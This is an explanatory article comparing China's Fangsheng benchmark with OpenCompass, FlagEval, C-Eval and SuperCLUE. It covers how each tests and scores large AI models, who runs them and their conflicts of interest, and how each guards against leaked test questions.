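# How CAICT's Fangsheng compares with other Chinese AI benchmarks and leaderboards

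## What is Fangsheng, and how does it test models?

Fangsheng (方升, English name FactTesting) is a system for testing large AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院), a research institute under China's industry ministry, runs it and releases results through an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). Four other Chinese projects do comparable work based on the same few ideas: OpenCompass at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, FlagEval at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the university project C-Eval, and SuperCLUE, which belongs to a group named CLUE.

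### Benchmarks, leaderboards and scoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, used to measure what a model can do. For example, it could be a thousand school mathematics problems with their correct answers. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. An operator can publish either a benchmark's questions or a ranking without publishing the other.

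Large models learn from text that developers gather across the internet, which can include test questions, either word for word or as close copies. This is called contamination. A contaminated model can answer from memory, which raises its score without improving its ability. A closed test set, in which the operator keeps the questions or the answers secret, makes contamination less likely, but outsiders cannot check the hidden material for mistakes.

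The simplest way to mark a model's answers is to have a program compare them with a key of stored solutions, each a letter, a number or a short phrase. For code, the key can be a set of tests that the model's program must pass. This method costs little to run and is repeatable, but it doesn't work for tasks with many good answers, such as writing a summary or a short story. For those, an operator can use a model judge, an AI model that marks an answer or picks the better of two, or it can ask people. On LMArena, the best-known site that asks people, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer, and the site ranks the models using the votes.

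CAICT's yearly report on the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), describes a general move towards mixing these methods, because marking against a key misses qualities such as creativity. It rates the LMArena votes as a very useful reference and warns that judge models such as Prometheus are still biased. Chinese test documents usually call marking against a key "objective" and marking by judgement "subjective". According to OpenCompass's *CompassBench 介绍*, the August 2024 edition of its own leaderboard used objective marking for knowledge and mathematics, subjective marking for language and reasoning, and both for code. Using both for code makes sense, since a computer can check whether a program runs more easily than whether its comments are any good.

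### The four parts

Fangsheng has four parts: a system of indicators, test methods, test datasets and test tools. The indicators define which abilities to test, and the methods define how to run the tests and score the answers. The datasets contain the questions, and the tools are the software that gives them to the models.

The fullest recent description is in CAICT and the CRRC research institute's *人工智能模数共振体系研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a study, written with the research arm of a state-owned train maker, of how data and models can improve each other. It covers version 3.0, which sorts the indicators into five families:

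| Family | What it tests |
|---|---|
| BOT (Basic-Oriented Test) | the model's basic attributes |
| GOT (General-Oriented Testing) | general abilities |
| AOT (Application-Oriented Testing) | abilities in applications |
| IOT (Industry-Oriented Testing) | abilities in particular industries |
| AIOT (Advanced Intelligence-Oriented Test) | advanced intelligence that CAICT expects of future models |

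CAICT's text does not define the families much further, but its January report gives some idea of the last one. It names WorldScore, FutureX and EvaLearn as early benchmarks for future abilities, including long-term memory, learning without a teacher, and forecasting.

The tools form a single platform, which CAICT describes as one system, one set of methods and any number of datasets. The platform stores test data, manages test runs, compares models head to head and shows rankings.

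CAICT treats finding the cause of a model's faults as more important than ranking models. It and the CRRC institute write that this is the core value of a benchmark, and they describe a loop for doing it. The tester breaks a poor score down into its component measures, lists the problems, and traces each one to a likely cause in the training data. If a model's accuracy is low, the developer should look for wrong labels. If it misses cases, the data probably lacks some situations, and if it handles new inputs badly, the data needs more variety. This fits Fangsheng's stated aim of establishing where Chinese models are strong and weak and advising companies on what to improve. That advice depends on knowing which tasks a model failed, which a leaderboard's total score doesn't show.

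Neither the January nor the May report gives the size of Fangsheng's question bank, how CAICT draws questions for each round of tests, or the length of the test cycle. These omissions matter because a score on two hundred questions is much less reliable than a score on twenty thousand, and a bank that supplies fresh questions each time is harder to memorise than one that repeats them.

CAICT also wants to build a tool for adaptive testing, which would guide how it chooses questions. The same report explains that an ordinary test set is a fixed sample, often cut from the same data as the training set, and may leave out situations that are common in real use. An adaptive system first sorts real uses into layers, then adjusts the mix of questions according to how often each situation occurs and how complex it is. It also picks measures to suit the model and the task. For a self-driving system,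 for example, response speed might be the basic measure, correct recognition of objects the core one, and performance in extreme weather a special one.

This should work well for diagnosis but is harder to use for rankings, because two models given different tests can be compared only if the operator puts their scores on a common scale, and the report gives no method for that. CAICT also plans to build simulated environments for testing several agents together, better ways to detect contamination, and judge models whose scores agree more closely with human scores.

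### The international standard

CAICT says this work also produced what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking large models. The English title it gives matches Recommendation F.748.44, *Assessment criteria for foundation models: Benchmark* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The ITU uses "foundation model" to mean a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks.

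The overview chapter has a heading for each of Fangsheng's four parts, under almost the same names: testing capabilities, testing datasets, testing method and testing tool. The next chapter sets requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness (whether a model keeps working when its input is noisy or odd). A chapter on evaluation covers automated and manual marking, and an appendix gives examples of use.

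ITU's record shows that the work was first registered in June 2024 and approved on 16 March 2025. It lists four editors, Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu, but not their employers, and the field for supporting members is blank. The evidence for a link to Fangsheng is therefore CAICT's own claim, though the match in structure makes it easy to believe.

The standard adds only limited credibility to Fangsheng. ITU recommendations are voluntary, and this one covers requirements and methods, so a tester could follow it and still write bad questions. The ITU also did not check Fangsheng's rankings when it approved the standard. In December 2025 the ITU followed it with F.748.77, a general framework for the workflow of assessing foundation models, including domain-specific ones. In China, the industry ministry's AI standards committee lists two related standards among its priorities, one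 on the overall technical requirements for large-model benchmarks and one on test methods for robots and other embodied AI.

### From language models to robots

CAICT's two reports do not date Fangsheng's versions or list the changes between them. Work on the system goes back to 2024, according to *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal About China's Large Language Models?*, published by Baidu Geek Talk, the engineering channel of the internet company Baidu. The plan for 2025 was to add tests of how well models understand images and generate images and video from text, along with some first tests of agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks on their own. By January 2026, CAICT was describing version 3.0.

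Fangsheng also became more prominent in CAICT's own publications. None of the eight charts in CAICT's *人工智能发展报告（2024年）* (2024) shows benchmark results. The January 2026 report opens with a Fangsheng chart and has a separate section on benchmarks.

One reason for the growth is saturation, which occurs when leading models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. CAICT writes that older test sets such as MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics) no longer test the limits of what models can do. More broadly, it complains that testing still resembles a school exam and that research on testing models in a changing environment has only just begun.

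By January 2026 Fangsheng's results spanned language models, multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), agents, and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other physical machines. CAICT placed abilities from all these fields on one chart, by how strong they are and how fast they are improving:

| | Weak so far | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Improving fast** | planning and decision-making, physical manipulation | basic reasoning, deep research, recognising scenes and actions |
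| **Improving slowly** | learning on its own, interaction between people and machines | following instructions, handling many languages |

This is probably the most informative conclusion CAICT has drawn from the system, since it combines several rounds of tests and does not depend on which model came first. It is also hard to check, because the accompanying text has no numbers and there is no obvious common unit for comparing how well a robot grips objects with how well a chatbot handles French.

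### The published results

By April 2025 the AIIA had completed six rounds of tests on more than 200 open-source and closed models. If testing began in 2024, that is an average of at least one round every two and a half months. On 9 April, at the alliance's 14th plenary meeting in Nanjing, Wei Kai, the head of its overall group, presented the first-quarter results. Baidu's Wenxin 4.5, a general multimodal model, came first in basic ability. Its Wenxin X1, which reasons at length and can call on software tools, came first in reasoning.

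These facts come from the winner's own outlet, Baidu Geek Talk, in a condensed repost. There is no strong reason to doubt the two first places, since Baidu is unlikely to have invented them for a public meeting with its competitors in the same alliance. But the account gives no scores or runners-up, so readers can't tell how large Baidu's lead was. It also doesn't specify which of the 200 models were in the two rankings.

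When CAICT summed up 2025, it listed nine models as representative of the leading language models in December: four American (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro) and five Chinese (Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Doubao-Seed-1.6). Baidu's Wenxin is not named. The list ends with "and others", so the omission does not prove that Wenxin had dropped out of the top group, but it suggests that ranking first in one quarter means little by the end of the year.

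Fangsheng's measure of those leading models' overall ability rose by 30% between the end of 2024 and December 2025. CAICT also gives a figure of more than 50% for multimodal understanding, which most naturally reads as a rise but could be a level. CAICT does not specify whether the 30% is a relative rise or a rise in points. If the average score started at 50 out of 100, a relative rise of 30% would take it to 65, and a rise of 30 points would take it to 80. CAICT also does not specify how it weights the separate abilities, or whether the models at both ends of the year answered the same questions. This last omission matters most because Fangsheng kept adding harder tests, and without some questions in common, the models' progress can't be separated from changes in the test.

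CAICT gives even less detail about agents. It concludes from its tests that agents can complete more complex tasks than models alone and that they are becoming more autonomous. In the chart, A stands for an agent and M for a model, and the caption names no product. The surrounding text gives no scores and doesn't describe the tasks, so a company could not use this information to choose an agent.

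### Fangsheng-Code 2.0

Fangsheng's programming test has more public detail than its other parts. CAICT released Fangsheng-Code 2.0 in September 2026, during the China International Fair for Trade in Services. The details here come from ITBear's *方升-Code2.0发布*, an unsigned summary on a technology news site.

Cao Feng, who heads the platform and engineering department of CAICT's AI institute, said existing tests of this kind use tasks remote from real development, data of uneven quality, and too few kinds of measure. Peng Xin, a vice-dean at Fudan University, compared most existing test sets to a contest of skills and said companies need a stress test. On this view, some models do very well on leaderboards but struggle with a company's actual code. CAICT had made much the same criticism in January of general benchmarks, which it thought were too far from practical use.

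The new version has more than 5,000 items from real projects, covering four kinds of task: writing code, fixing defects, writing unit tests (small programs that check one part of a larger program), and interpreting technical documents. The designers selected 287 test cases from these and sorted them into basic, advanced and expert levels. ITBear calls the grading "dynamic" but doesn't explain what changes, or say whether a model's score comes from the 287 cases or the full set.

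If a model passes half of 287 cases, and we treat the cases as a random sample, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points either way. If the three levels are about equal in size, each has some 96 cases, and the margin within one level is about ten points. Two models that take exactly the same cases can be compared slightly more precisely, but a gap of two or three points between models ranked next to each other would still mean little. With all 5,000 items, the margin for the whole test would shrink to about one and a half points. The smaller set has the advantage that experts can check 287 cases by hand.

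The scoring uses five groups of measures, and ITBear identifies three of them: code quality, engineering value, and efficiency and cost. Engineering value covers whether the code follows a company's coding rules, whether it passes a static scan (an automated check for faults that doesn't run the code), and whether other programmers could maintain it. Efficiency and cost includes the amount of code produced per unit of time and the resources consumed.

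Most of this is a clear improvement on counting correct answers. Code that works now but can't be changed later costs a company money, and a simple pass rate doesn't measure this. The measure of output per unit of time is more doubtful, because a long program is often worse than a short one that does the same job. Much depends on how CAICT weighs speed against quality, but ITBear doesn't report the weights. It also doesn't explain how the testers judge maintainability, which could be done by a program, a model judge or a person.

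Cao said the test should shift from measuring whether a model can produce code to measuring whether it can keep completing complex engineering work reliably. The 2.0 release is perhaps only a start towards that. CAICT plans to add longer tasks and cases in which several agents work together, and it has arranged for several large technology companies to help build the data. ITBear's report on the launch does not include any model scores.

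## Who runs the main Chinese benchmarks, and what interests do they have?

CAICT plans to have technology companies help build the data for Fangsheng-Code 2.0, so some of them could supply questions for a test that their own models take. This isn't necessarily improper, since realistic programming tasks have to come from real code. Still, an operator's interests can affect its results when it ranks its own models, relies on tested companies for money or data, or answers to a ministry that would prefer a particular result. An operator that also writes standards has a reason to want its own method to become the official one.

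### CAICT and its ministry

CAICT dates from 1957, according to *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*, a description on the website of the Car Connectivity Consortium, an industry group for connecting phones and cars. CAICT's *新基建产品手册* (2020), a catalogue of its research and support for local governments and industry, gives its legal status as a *shiye danwei* (事业单位), a type of Chinese public body that is neither a government department nor an ordinary company. New America's *Profile* (2018) describes CAICT as the industry ministry's think tank, with "significant regulatory roles". It is unclear how much of its income comes from the ministry and how much from companies.

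CAICT is not a prominent developer of large models, and none of the nine leading models it named for December 2025 is its own. This is its main advantage over Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, which both build models.

Its ministry is less neutral, because part of the ministry's job is to make China's AI industry grow. *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, reports that Du Guangda, a deputy director general from the ministry, gave the keynote speech at the alliance's April 2026 meeting in Wuhan. He set out the ministry's priorities, including wider use of AI in industry and stronger models. The ministry therefore has a reason to welcome results in which Chinese models do well, though this is not evidence that it has ever changed a result.

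The same few people also work on both the testing and the standards. Wei Kai, who presented Fangsheng's results in April 2025, heads CAICT's AI institute and is secretary general of MIIT/TC1, the ministry's AI standards committee. Large-model evaluation is one of the committee's main subjects. By April 2026 it had more than 1,000 member organisations and had issued 23 standards for the sector, with 261 more proposed or in preparation. If the committee adopts methods close to Fangsheng's, CAICT will benefit as a tester from rules it helped write.

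CAICT openly wants this influence. In its January 2026 report, it argues that long-running benchmarks can support regulation and provide data for more precise industrial policy. A ranking used in this way can help or harm a company more than one that only customers read.

### The alliance and its members

Most of the companies that Fangsheng might test belong to the AIIA, the industry alliance that releases its results. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, Luong and Arnold (2021) examined the AIIA's membership list from March 2020. Of the 567 named members, 511 were companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance. The list is now old, but the alliance still presents itself as a meeting place for industry and government.

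A group of institutions led by four state bodies, including the industry ministry, set up the AIIA in October 2017. Although the alliance is formally market-driven and dominated by companies, state-owned enterprises and government members held nearly half of the vice-chair positions, compared with 19 percent of the places in the next tier and 9 percent of ordinary memberships. Luong and Arnold conclude that the alliance's work probably follows the central government's priorities where they differ from companies' priorities. The link to the ministry has lasted. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) names Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister, as chair of the alliance's strategic committee.

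The AIIA has also helped to distribute public money. The company iDeepWise won the alliance's 2018 medical AI competition and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years, and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. But there is no documented case of a Fangsheng score deciding a subsidy. The alliance has also argued that authoritative third parties such as itself, not private companies, should set standards for AI chips.

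Fangsheng may face pressure from two sides. Member companies want to rank well, and the state wants the industry as a whole to look strong. These aims can conflict, because the alliance has hundreds of companies to satisfy and only one can rank first.

### Companies as partners, suppliers and test subjects

The evidence for the data arrangement comes from ITBear, which doesn't name the companies and cites an unnamed expert who helped build the system. *2026年服贸会"智能原生软件变革与创新交流活动"顺利举办* (2026), published on the Chinese news portal 中华网, also supports the general point. It lists Fudan, Tianjin, Beihang and Northeastern universities as partners in the release, along with unnamed "related companies". At the same event, Fan Na, who evaluates coding agents at Huawei, described how the company uses the Fangsheng system to control the quality of the agents' work.

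A company that supplies tasks from its own code may have trained its model on that code. Suppose it provides 500 of the 5,000 items, and its model solves 80% of those but only 50% of the rest. Its total score would be 53%, instead of the 50% it would get without that advantage. The three-point gain is twice the margin of error on a test of this size, so it could easily change the order of two close competitors.

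Companies reportedly help with Fangsheng's data, which would create a conflict of interest if a supplier's model also took the test. No such case is documented. CAICT could address the conflict by leaving a company's own items out of that company's score, or by publishing how much each company supplied, but ITBear doesn't mention either rule.

CAICT also has a testing and certification business under the brand China Telecommunication Technology Labs, and it runs many assessments of AI products, including its first batch for marketing and customer-service platforms. The launch event for Fangsheng-Code 2.0 also included the first "AI+software" assessment results of 2026 and certificates for 30 examples of good practice. It is unclear what companies pay for these assessments, or whether they pay to enter Fangsheng at all. CAICT therefore has a documented commercial interest as an organisation,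 but none is documented for its model rankings.

CAICT works closely with the companies it assesses. In June 2026 it and ten companies, including Huawei Cloud, JD Cloud and Ant Group's digital technology arm, launched a programme to improve the speed and reliability of online model services. 凤凰网's *中国信通院联合10家企业启动"Token服务能力攀登计划"* (2026) reports that they published the first results the same day, and that the whole first batch had passed. To pass, a service had to generate at least 55 tokens (small units of text) per second, produce the first token within 0.9 seconds and answer 99.9% of requests.

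Passing was probably not easy, since the eleven Chinese services running DeepSeek-R1 that CAICT measured in September 2025 averaged about 27 tokens per second. But when every service on a list has passed, customers can't tell which is best or whether others tried and failed.

The voice-technology company Unisound had a similar experience in July. Its agent product passed a first-batch security assessment at a forum that CAICT co-hosted, according to a company notice carried by the Beijing news site 千龙网, *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (2026). At the same forum, Unisound became a founding member of an open-source community that CAICT had started.

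### Can CAICT publish bad news?

CAICT already publishes some unflattering findings. In its January report, it rated leading Chinese language models roughly level with foreign ones in basic ability but clearly behind in reasoning, which it considered one of the main reasons for the overall gap. CAICT could have left that out if it only wanted to please its ministry. The report also covers a separate CAICT assessment of training data at several large state-owned enterprises, which found repeated content, missing detail, and material unrelated to the business it was meant to serve.

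Neither of these findings identifies a company that did badly. When CAICT does name companies or models, the results are mostly flattering: the nine models it chose to represent the leading group, Baidu's two first places, and the firms that passed an assessment. This pattern suits an industry alliance, because criticizing the whole sector does little harm to any single member. A harder test of its independence would be whether it publishes a full table of results with a large member near the bottom.

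CAICT built its AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 companies, research institutes and universities, and the test bank now has more than a million items and over 80 attack templates. Working with them probably made the benchmark broader than CAICT could have made it alone, but it also lets some companies help build a test of their own products' safety.

### Two laboratories with models of their own

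Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs OpenCompass, has a more direct conflict of interest because it also develops the InternLM family of models, so it is partly judging its own work when it includes them on a leaderboard. The laboratory opened in 2020 with the support of the Shanghai government. It built the first InternLM model with SenseTime, whose own models could also be ranked.

The laboratory also publishes training data. CAICT's report describes one collection with more than 11.5 million items in eight languages, including Thai, Russian and Arabic. Developers who use such data have another connection to the laboratory that may later test their models, although public data is equally open to all of them.

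OpenCompass is an active project, used mainly by researchers and companies that build models. *OpenCompass* (2026), by the OpenCompass Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes software that can run more than 100 test sets and has built-in support for the cloud systems of Alibaba and ByteDance's Volcengine. Alibaba and ByteDance both make models that OpenCompass could rank. The built-in support shows only that the software works on their systems, not that they pay for it.

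The best safeguard is the open software, which lets anyone with enough computing power rerun a public test and see whether InternLM gets the same score. This helps less with open-ended tasks, where the software can use a judge model to compare each answer with one from a leading closed model. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has a competing model of its own, picks both the judge and the reference answer. Readers can also check whether InternLM ranks higher on the laboratory's own leaderboard than on tests run by others.

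BAAI, which runs FlagEval, is in a similar position. It is a non-profit research institute that started in 2018 with backing from the Beijing city government and the science ministry. It released the large WuDao model in 2021, and both the Aquila language models and FlagEval in 2023. It has also produced software that helps models run on different makes of chip, so it has reasons to cooperate with hardware companies as well as model developers. It is unclear whether any of them fund FlagEval or supply its questions.

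Both laboratories have a conflict of interest over their own models, whether or not anyone has acted on it. Their sponsors could also pressure them, because city governments like to see local institutes succeed, but there is no documented case of a city government interfering with OpenCompass or FlagEval.

### A university team and an independent group

Researchers mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and the University of Edinburgh released C-Eval as an academic benchmark in 2023, and developers of Chinese models soon began to quote their scores on it. The team isn't a commercial laboratory with a flagship model to promote, and it doesn't answer to the industry ministry as CAICT does, so it is probably freer to publish awkward results.

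A research team's benchmark can be quite independent and still go out of date. The team gets credit for creating it but much less for maintaining it, and students and staff move on.

CLUE began in 2019 as a community effort to test how well programs understood Chinese, and started SuperCLUE in 2023. It presents SuperCLUE as a neutral third party, and both developers and the companies choosing between their models are interested in the results. CLUE isn't overseen by a ministry or backed by a large laboratory, so it avoids pressure from either, but there is still the question of who funds its work.

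It is unclear which services SuperCLUE sells, and to whom. This matters more for SuperCLUE than for the other operators because a small group could come to depend on a few customers. If a developer could buy private tests before a public ranking, for example, it could try several versions of a model and enter only the best. The group could reduce this risk by naming its customers and counting every version it tested for them.

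### The national standard and its authors

The five efforts are connected in practice. CAICT's January report lists OpenCompass and OpenAI's Evals among the open tools that have made testing faster and broader, but it doesn't claim that Fangsheng runs on OpenCompass. OpenCompass can run the C-Eval test set. The most formal link is the Standardization Administration of China's national standard GB/T 45288.2-2025, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025), which took effect in February 2025.

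More than 70 organisations drafted it, including BAAI, Tsinghua and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center (上海人工智能创新中心), which appears to be the legal name of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tsinghua's inclusion doesn't show that anyone from C-Eval took part. CAICT and CLUE are not among the listed drafters.

CAICT's absence probably reflects a division of labour. A national committee for information technology oversaw the drafting, while CAICT works mainly through the ministry's own committee and the ITU. The two networks still overlap, since Beihang and Tianjin universities helped draft the national standard and are partners in Fangsheng-Code.

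Many tested companies were also drafters, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei Cloud, SenseTime and Zhipu. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance were not, although all three had models in CAICT's leading group in December 2025. It is normal for companies to help write technical standards, and they know a good deal about testing, but established companies may favour measures on which they already do well.

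The standard covers 46 typical tasks, from sorting text to generating video with sound. Testers must use at least 200 items for each ability, run the test three times and average the results. Averaging evens out differences in a model's answers between runs, but it doesn't correct for an unlucky choice of questions, which can still leave a margin of error of about seven points either way.

The standard suggests checking several model judges against each other and requires some human review. Human markers can score answers from one to five on eight qualities, including relevance, truthfulness and harmfulness. Harmful content includes anything that conflicts with China's "core socialist values", so a model's political conformity can affect its score.

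The standard does not restrict who may do the testing. Both model providers and users can apply it, so a company can follow it while testing its own model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *认知对齐·场景深耕·生态协同*, see this as part of a wider problem, in which evaluators around the world have no common rules on independence, transparency or accountability. They want governments to accredit and supervise testers, and third-party testers to set up safeguards against conflicts of interest, avoid any ties of interest to the organisations they test, and keep auditable records.

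They work at China Telecom, which runs a rival testing platform called Tiangang, and at least three of them appear to have helped draft the national standard. Their advice is still sound, but a complete ban on ties would exclude most of the organisations that know how to test large models. Requiring operators to publish their members, customers and data suppliers next to each ranking would be more realistic.

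| Operator | Backing | Own models | Known commercial ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT with AIIA (Fangsheng) | Industry ministry; alliance made up mostly of companies | No prominent ones | Testing and certification business; companies reportedly help build coding data; fees for Fangsheng unclear |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (OpenCompass) | Shanghai government | InternLM | Built the first InternLM with SenseTime; payments for testing unclear |
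| BAAI (FlagEval) | Beijing government and science ministry | WuDao, Aquila | Payments for testing unclear |
| C-Eval team | Universities | No flagship model | Unclear |
| CLUE (SuperCLUE) | Community group; funding unclear | Unclear | Services and customers unclear |

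## What can outsiders check, and how does each benchmark handle leaked questions?

Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked into Model A's training data. Model A answers 60% of the 700 unseen questions correctly and 95% of the leaked ones, so it gets 705 right (420 + 285) and scores 70.5%. Model B, which trained on none of the questions, scores 68%, so A ranks first even though B is better on unseen questions.

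With these two models, A overtakes B once about 23% of the test has leaked. Readers who see only the two totals can't tell this has happened. If the operator also published every answer from both models, someone who found the 300 leaked questions could remove them and rank the models again.

Benchmark operators can keep their questions secret to make leaks less likely, but then outsiders can't repeat the test and have to take the results on trust.

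Each round of testing can also expose secret questions. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so a benchmark operator has to send its questions there to test them, and the developer could keep a copy. Replacing the questions often is the best protection, but it costs money and makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

In Lei Jing's *大模型榜单，能不能信？* (2026), an article for the Chinese outlet AIX财经, doctoral student Li Yan describes two common ways developers raise benchmark scores. They can train a model on the original questions, or on copies with the numbers changed. They can also work out which topics a test covers and generate large amounts of similar practice material. The second method works even when the questions are secret, as long as the developer knows roughly what is in the test.

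### C-Eval

Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023) are very open about C-Eval's questions in their paper, *C-EVAL*. The 13,948 questions cover 52 subjects and are all multiple-choice, with four options and one correct answer. The researchers took 1,409 from middle-school exams, 1,594 from high-school exams, 6,249 from university courses and 4,696 from professional exams, such as those for doctors, accountants and civil servants. Eight difficult subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry also form a separate test called C-Eval Hard.

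A program checks the multiple-choice answers against a key, and random guessing would score about 25%. Of the eleven models the team tested for the launch, only GPT-4 averaged more than 60%, with a score of 66.4%.

The team tried to avoid contamination through its choice of sources. It did not use official national exams such as the *gaokao*, the university entrance exam, because copies are all over the internet. Most of the questions came from mock exams and small local exams. Students at leading universities shared some of the others, and the team licensed about 2,000 from Weipu, a site that doesn't offer its questions freely. Most of the material was in PDF or Word files, which are harder to collect automatically than web pages.

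This was sensible, but it mainly protected the test against models that already existed. Once the team put all the questions into one clean dataset, later developers could easily get them. C-Eval's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows about 36,900 downloads.

The team's other protection was to withhold most of the answers:

| Part | Questions | Purpose | Answers at launch |
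|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 260 | Worked examples to put in the prompt | Public |
| Validation | 1,346 | Adjusting settings before the real test | Public |
| Test | 12,342 | The final score | Withheld |

Lei Jing wrote in June 2026 that the questions and standard answers of major tests such as MMLU and C-Eval are mostly public. This is true of C-Eval's questions but probably not of its answers. The team released answers to 1,606 questions, about 12% of the total, and there is no sign that it has released the rest. The Hugging Face page lists its last update as 27 July 2025, with no description of what changed, so the update may have included more answers.

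Withholding the answers only slows cheating down. A developer can ask a strong model or a teacher to answer the questions, and many of the original mock exams probably came with answer keys.

The marking system also reveals a little about the correct answers. C-Eval's submission page lets users upload their model's answers five times a day and returns a separate score for each subject. By changing one answer in each of the 52 subjects on every attempt, a user could check 260 answers a day. Checking one guess for every test question would take at least seven weeks. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, and it would usually be easier to have a strong model answer the questions. It is also unclear whether the marking service still runs.

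A more basic weakness is that developers run the test themselves. They submit a file of answer letters, which doesn't prove which model produced them. They also choose whether the result appears on the public leaderboard, so a company can leave out a bad score. At launch, the team had permission to publish results only for models with open weights or a public interface, which excluded Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen and iFLYTEK's Xinghuo. The team hoped the developers of these models would submit results later.

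Readers also need to know which part of C-Eval a company's score comes from. The EvalScope testing tool defaults to the 1,346 validation questions, whose answers are all public, according to its guide *C-Eval*. Each subject has few validation questions. Computer networks has only 19, so one more correct answer raises that subject's score by more than five points.

The two parts allow a simple contamination check. The team divided the questions at random, so a model that hasn't trained on the public validation answers should do about equally well on both parts. If a model gets 90% on the validation part and 80% on the test part, it has probably trained on those answers. A gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

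*NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai test of legal knowledge, uses this check deliberately. It releases 498 of its 1,670 items, keeps 500 hidden for the leaderboard, and holds the other 672 in reserve to replace the hidden ones if they leak. C-Eval could use the same comparison, but it would work less well because all its questions are public. A developer that had worked out the test answers could train on both parts, which would remove the gap in scores between them.

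### OpenCompass

Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass is easier to check because the laboratory publishes the software that runs the tests. *OpenCompass*, its May 2026 paper, divides the process into four steps:

1. **Configuration:** the user chooses the models, test sets, prompts and scoring method in a settings file.
2. **Inference:** the software splits the work into small jobs, gives the questions to the models and saves their answers.
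3. **Evaluation:** it tidies up the saved answers, compares them with the correct ones and calculates scores.
4. **Visualisation:** it combines the scores into a summary.

A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's score, but someone with the same settings file can repeat the same test. Anyone who runs the software can also read the model's saved answers and see whether the program marked them unfairly.

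OpenCompass scores answers in three main ways. It can apply fixed rules, for example by finding the chosen letter or checking whether two mathematical formulas match. It can use a model as a judge. It can also combine the two, accepting the answers that the rules mark as correct and sending the rest to the judge.

The combined method takes less computation than having the judge mark everything, and it accepts correct answers that the rules reject because of an unusual format. But the judge can only change a mark from wrong to right, so the combined score is never lower than the score from the rules alone. If the rules accept 700 of 1,000 answers and the judge accepts another 100, the model gets 80%. But if 20 of those 100 answers were wrong, it should have got 78%. The software reports the scores from the rules, the judge and the combination separately, so readers can see how much the judge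 changed the result.

The laboratory's academic leaderboard ranks models on six tests of instruction-following, expert knowledge, science, mathematics, general knowledge and programming. All six tests are public, and the overall score is a plain average that anyone can recalculate. In the May paper, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.32 and the Chinese model GLM-5 scored 78.98. About 1.6 points of that 2.3-point gap came from one test, Humanity's Last Exam. A reader who doesn't care about very hard academic questions could reasonably treat the two models as almost equal.

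Public tests can leak, and the paper doesn't describe any contamination check by the laboratory. LiveCodeBench, the programming test, keeps adding new problems from coding competitions. The paper therefore describes it as free of contamination, but that is true only for models that finished training before the problems appeared. The leaderboard uses version 6, so newer models are more likely to have been trained on its problems.

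The laboratory also has its own test, CompassBench, which the May paper doesn't cover. It is unclear how many of its questions are secret, how often the laboratory replaces them, or whether it publishes the models' answers. Nobody can rerun CompassBench without its questions, so open software doesn't make every OpenCompass ranking repeatable.

### FlagEval

FlagEval organises its tests by ability, task and measure. For example, a tester might examine a model's reasoning through question answering and score its accuracy. This makes it easier to see what a score refers to, but it doesn't prevent the questions from leaking.

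It is unclear whether BAAI keeps some of FlagEval's questions secret, how often it changes them, or how much its latest reports disclose about prompts and raw answers. These details matter more than usual because BAAI develops its own models. If it does keep some questions secret, outsiders would need to know that the people who train those models can't see them.

### SuperCLUE

SuperCLUE began with three kinds of test. In *SuperCLUE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) first collected about 9,900 user votes on a site that works like LMArena, then sorted users' questions into ten types, such as small talk, writing, coding and safety.

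The benchmark has 600 open-ended questions based on these types. Half stand alone, and the other half add a follow-up question to test whether the model can continue a conversation. The 300 standalone questions also have multiple-choice versions. GPT-3.5 wrote the options, and people corrected them.

GPT-4 judged the answers to open-ended questions by comparing each model's answer with ChatGPT's. A model's score was the share of comparisons it won or tied. The multiple-choice score was the share of correct answers.

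The three tests gave quite different pictures:

| Model | Users' votes (won or tied) | Open-ended questions (won or tied) | Multiple-choice (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 86.69% | 57.94% | 60.67% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 85.63% | 36.50% | 57.67% |
| RWKV-world-7B | 80.15% | 12.45% | 19.67% |
| MOSS | 69.01% | 21.14% | 41.00% |

Users ranked RWKV well ahead of MOSS, but it scored lower than MOSS on both of the other tests. Its multiple-choice score was even below the 25% expected from guessing. The multiple-choice test also separated models poorly. Six Chinese models scored within two points of each other on it, a gap of only six questions, while their scores on the open-ended questions ranged from 22% to 50%. Xu and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions alone don't reflect what users prefer, but that combining them with open-ended questions predicts user preferences better.

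The seven models that received user votes won or tied about 80% of their comparisons on average. If they took part about equally often, roughly 60% of all votes must have been ties, which didn't help separate the models.

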